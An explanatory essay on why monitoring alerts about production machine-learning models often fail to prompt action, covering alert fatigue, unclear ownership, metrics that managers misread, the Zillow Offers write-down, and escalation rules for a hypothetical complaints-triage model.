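Most warnings never reach the right person, and those that do may still change nothing. Suppose the complaints company had counted the letters its model scored each month. When the scanner began to fail, the count would have dropped from 1,300 to 900, and the monitoring software would have alerted an engineer. For the alert to help the customers whose letters had gone missing, the engineer would have had to notice it and find whoever was responsible for the scanner. A manager would then have needed to understand the problem, take it more seriously than the month's good results, and have the power to act.

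### Too many alerts

*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 18 engineers responsible for live models in areas such as chatbots, self-driving vehicles and finance. Many put alerts on every input and every prediction. One described people "getting bombed with these alerts". Another estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and said engineers typically ignored most of them. Some teams silenced alerts altogether, which could hide a real fall in performance.

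Suppose the complaints company's software sends 200 alerts a month, and two of them concern customers in danger. If an engineer has time to investigate 20 and can't tell which ones matter, they have a 19% chance of investigating at least one of those two.

Better thresholds would help, but one interviewee said that "no one knows how to set" them. When the engineer who chose a threshold leaves, their replacement may not know what it was for. An earlier version of the study, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), quotes an engineer whose company was building a tool to reduce the noise by checking which alerts people had acted on. Such a tool could hide a useful alert, such as the one about letters, if engineers had ignored it because the scanner wasn't their job.

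*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports similar complaints from a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Respondents said that monitoring gave them extra work, thresholds were hard to set, and frequent alerts wore them out. Two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, so the results may not apply to large companies. The paper also cites earlier research with 188 practitioners, which found that most live models had no monitoring.

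### Alerts that belong to nobody

Six of the people Shankar and colleagues interviewed described on-call rotations, in which one engineer is responsible for a model for a week or two, opens a ticket for each problem and writes a report at the end. New engineers found this frightening because they didn't know where to look, so one company had them shadow a colleague first.

The engineer on call who receives an alert is often not responsible for whatever caused it. At the complaints company, the engineer might send the ticket about missing letters to the data team, who find that every file they received is intact. The post room then confirms that the scanner is on and working through the pile. Each team has checked its own part without finding out why the letters are missing.

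*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources. Thirty-one reported trouble tracing a fault through connected parts of a system, and 30 reported unclear responsibilities or missing skills. Only ten sources offered any help with responsibilities and skills, mostly through simpler dashboards and better documentation. The review lists how to divide responsibility between teams and who handles escalation as unsolved problems.

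It also found that software now does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do most of the investigating. A company that buys a more sensitive detector may therefore just give the same few people more alerts to investigate. Many of the sources were vendors' websites, so these counts show which problems people write about, not how often they occur.

### Metrics that managers can't use

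Suppose the engineer reports to the director of customer care that "letter-channel volume is down 31% and the score distribution is stable". The director might reasonably conclude that customers now prefer the web form.

*Are Metrics Enough?* (Suh, Appleby and colleagues, 2022) examines this kind of conversation at a large pharmaceutical company. The researchers interviewed seven data scientists and six subject experts from areas such as drug safety, quality assurance and finance. In sessions of about an hour, they asked everyone what they would need to know before recommending a model, how they had judged one at work, and how the two groups could communicate better. They sorted the answers by theme and found that the median data scientist brought up performance metrics 11 times, and the median expert 3.5 times.

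The experts wanted to know where a score came from and what counted as a good one. One said that users would often be "too embarrassed to say, I don't get what you're talking about". A data scientist said her team kept definitions on spare slides in case anyone asked, but users who were too embarrassed to ask wouldn't see them. The experts also wanted to know a model's weaknesses and their practical consequences, and one pointed out that people would drink the water whose quality a model was predicting.

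About six months later, four of the experts watched two presentations, each comparing an old model with a new one. The first, about cars' fuel economy, gave only a table of metrics. The second, about house prices, explained the data and terms, used charts, and gave examples where the new model did worse than the old one. The experts rated these examples 6.75 out of 7 for helpfulness and gave 7 to a coloured chart of errors in different groups. They gave a bar chart only 2.75 because the two models looked almost the same on it, so adding charts isn't enough.

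The test was very small, and the experts always saw the improved presentation second. They rated how helpful it was, which doesn't show that they made better decisions. The study also deliberately left out executives, who may know less about the subject and have only five minutes.

One person interviewed by Shankar and colleagues thought engineers should show their bosses "the same business metrics that everyone else is held accountable to". That would make reports easier to understand, but a business metric such as customer satisfaction can also be a poor proxy.

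### Good news that outweighs a warning

Managers usually see warnings alongside good news. OpenAI's managers had both testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update and good user ratings when they decided to launch it. Good news can be especially persuasive when it comes from staff who sincerely believe a tool is helping them.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviewed studies that compared such beliefs with measurements. Some of the studies tested AI scribes, which listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's notes.

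| Who used the tool | What people expected or believed | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| 16 experienced programmers, on 246 tasks in their own projects | Tasks would take 24% less time | Tasks took 19% more time |
| Programmers who all built the same simple web server | They were about 35% more productive | They finished 56% faster |
| Doctors using Microsoft's DAX scribe | Microsoft advertised five minutes saved per appointment | No clear effect on time spent on notes |
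| 252 doctors using a scribe | 86.5% thought they spent less time on notes | No link between what doctors thought and how their time had changed |

The programmers in the first row still believed afterwards that the tool had saved them 20% of their time, so if a manager had asked, they would have said it was a success.

Lobentanzer gives three main reasons for these gaps. First, people often don't use the tool. In the trial that included DAX, doctors used their scribes in only about a third of appointments, so a scribe that saved a minute per use would save an average of 20 seconds per appointment. Second, people spend time checking and correcting what the tool produces. Third, what was promised may differ from what was measured, such as a doctor's whole workload versus the time spent on notes.

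The first trial used tools from early 2025, so the 19% is a poor guide to what today's agents can do. The finding that people misjudged their own speed is more useful here, though the second row shows that they can also underestimate a benefit. Some of the review's comparisons are weak. For example, it compares IBM's figure for Watson's agreement with doctors on lung cancer (96%) with a Korean study's figure for colon cancer (49%). The review also compares expectations with results, not executives' opinions with their staff's, so it can't show which group is wrong more often.

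### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. The business set its offers using an algorithm and the advice of pricing specialists, then repaired and resold the homes. Zillow closed it in 2021. Naveed and colleagues' survey lists Zillow Offers among the failures that show why models need monitoring, but whether the model was mainly to blame is still disputed.

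On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices". The company also said that it lacked the capacity to renovate and resell homes quickly enough. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow had bought 9,680 homes in the quarter and sold only 3,032.

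Journalists and financial analysts had already revealed some of the trouble, according to a 2024 court order that Zillow Group (2026) included in an appeal to the Supreme Court. On 17 October, Bloomberg reported that Zillow Offers would stop buying homes for the rest of the year. Two weeks later, KeyBanc analysts found that Zillow was listing many homes for less than it had paid. Bloomberg then reported that Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion. As the order describes them, these reports showed that Zillow was in trouble, but not whether the model or its managers had set the prices too high.

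Investors who sued Zillow claimed that managers overrode the model. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarises their allegations in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022). According to the investors, Zillow wanted to reach 5,000 purchases a month but was missing its targets, so it began Project Ketchup. Managers allegedly added "overlays" that raised offers well above what the algorithm and the pricing analysts had indicated. Offers allegedly rose by an average of 4% to 8% from about June to August 2021. Zillow also allegedly cut what it paid contractors, who began refusing jobs, and unsold homes piled up.

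According to the 2024 order, the investors alleged that Zillow's purchases more than doubled in a single quarter after the overlays began, and that Zillow attributed the increase to better pricing models and strong demand. If that is true, managers had raised the number of purchases by paying more for homes, and that number made the business look healthy.

An earlier good result may also have misled Zillow's managers. The chief operating officer said the company aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on each home but had made nearly 6% in the second quarter, largely because house prices had risen. A profit that far above the range is also a sign that the forecasts were wrong. The investors alleged that Zillow had decided its model was underestimating price rises, so managers may have seen the overlays as a correction.

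The public figures don't show how much of the loss came from the model. The write-down averages about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 homes. The 7,000 homes in Bloomberg's report were worth about $400,000 each, so overlays of 4% to 8% would have added $16,000 to $32,000 to each offer. That could explain anywhere from half to all of the write-down, but forecasts that were too high by the same amount would have produced the same loss.

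Separating the losses caused by Zillow's model from those caused by managers raising its prices would require the model's price, the final offer and the later sale price for each home. If the model suggested $400,000, managers added $24,000, and Zillow could have broken even by paying $395,000, it would lose $29,000, with $5,000 due to the model and $24,000 due to the managers' increase. This division is debatable, because the owner might have refused an offer of $400,000, and then Zillow would have lost nothing.

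The courts haven't resolved the question either. In 2022, the judge assumed that the allegations were true, as the law requires at that stage, and the 2024 and 2025 rulings were about whether the investors could sue as a group. On 5 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). Later that month, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). If the court approves the settlement, the case will end without a trial.

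### The same finding, written twice

A year after launch, the complaints model was predicting escalations better but reaching fewer customers in danger. The engineers could report this as a set of metrics:

> Fast-track precision rose from 60% to 70%. The correlation between escalation and danger among selected complaints fell from 0.27 to 0.06. The estimated danger rate among unselected complaints is 2.0%, within the 2% limit. The status is green, and we will continue to monitor.

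They could also report it as a statement about the model's purpose, with a decision attached:

> The model is meant to reach customers in danger of losing their home or going without food or medicine. At launch it reached about 300 of the 400 who write to us each month. It now reaches about 220, so about 80 more people a month (probably between 25 and 135) wait three weeks. The director of customer care needs to choose between two options by noon on Friday. Restoring the launch version would take a day and should reach about 80 more of these customers a month. Keeping the new version and phoning the 900 customers in the ordinary queue whose complaints show warning signs could reach up to 144 more, but would take 225 staff hours a month. If the director hasn't decided by then, the lead engineer will restore the launch version.

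Both reports are accurate. A busy director would probably read the first as good news, because it opens with an improvement and ends with a green status. It also contains no request, so the director can file it without deciding anything.

The second includes a comparison with the previous model and a clear link to the purpose, both of which Suh and colleagues' experts asked for. It also gives the director a choice between reaching more people and spending less. The engineers could write it only because the company had phoned customers in the ordinary queue.

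### Who can stop the model

An engineer who discovers a serious problem on a Friday evening may not be allowed to pause the model. Managers have good reasons to limit this power, because pausing a model can also cause harm. If the complaints company switched its model off and chose 1,000 complaints at random, the fast track would reach only about 40 customers in danger, compared with 220 now. If it went back to the launch version, the fast track would reach about 300. The power to pause a model is therefore of little use without a tested alternative.

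The company can write down in advance who decides, how quickly, and what happens if they don't.

| Warning | Who decides | Time limit | What happens if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 99.5% of complaints reach the model in full | Lead engineer | Four hours | Staff sort the affected complaints by hand |
| Fewer than 20% of fast-track customers are in danger | Quality manager | One week | Two independent reviewers check 150 cases |
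| At least an 80% chance that the ordinary queue is over its 2% limit | Director of customer care | Two weeks | The board asks the auditors to investigate |
| At least a 99% chance that it is over the limit | Lead engineer | One day | The last version that passed its tests replaces the current one |

The first rule has to count every complaint the company receives, including letters that the scanner can't read.

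The lead engineer can act on the most serious warning without permission from the director, who runs the fast track. The rules could require the director to give a written reason for bringing back the suspended version and to send a copy to the board. This would make it harder to carry on as before unnoticed, though it wouldn't prevent a bad decision.

### How good the evidence for these remedies is

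Researchers know much more about how to detect a problem than about how to get an organisation to respond. Of the 94 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review, 78 presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or in controlled conditions, and only nine reported tests in live use. The tests mostly measured things such as accuracy and speed, and seldom measured effects on staff or the business.

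Naming an owner is sensible, and the on-call rotations in Shankar and colleagues' study show that companies can do it. But the engineers on those rotations still ignored most of their alerts. The study also didn't compare models with and without owners, so it can't show how much difference an owner makes.

Four of the 18 engineers described minimum standards agreed in advance, such as 95% accuracy for a model that classifies images. The team counts a model that falls below the standard as broken, so nobody has to argue about whether the drop matters. NIST's workshop participants also wanted such thresholds. The interviews suggest that a standard makes a failure clearer, but they don't show that managers act sooner because of it.

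The evidence for giving someone the power to pause a model is weaker still. Naveed and colleagues found mainly filters that block unacceptable output and software that retrains a model automatically, neither of which shows what happens when a person has the authority to stop the model. American bank supervisors recommend that reviewers have enough standing to get changes made, but they base this on professional judgement, not experiments. The best argument for giving someone this power is that a warning can't protect anyone if nobody who receives it is allowed to act on it.

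Joint reviews have slightly more direct support. At one company in Shankar and colleagues' study, three people met every week to go through the model's failed predictions. At another, the product team had to approve every change to the model. Suh and colleagues' follow-up suggests that subject experts find a model easier to judge when data scientists explain its weaknesses, but only four people took part. In a review, Lobentanzer recommends that users and developers write down the benefits they expect, in numbers, so they can compare them with the results. The review proposes a planning form for this but doesn't report a trial of it.

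A company with many models could test these remedies itself. It could choose half of its models at random, give each one an owner with the power to pause it, and record how long every warning takes to get a decision. If the share of warnings decided within a week rose from 30% to 60%, about 40 warnings in each group would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more warnings if those about the same model tended to get the same treatment. Someone outside both groups should also check whether the decisions were good, since an owner could meet every deadline by dismissing warnings.
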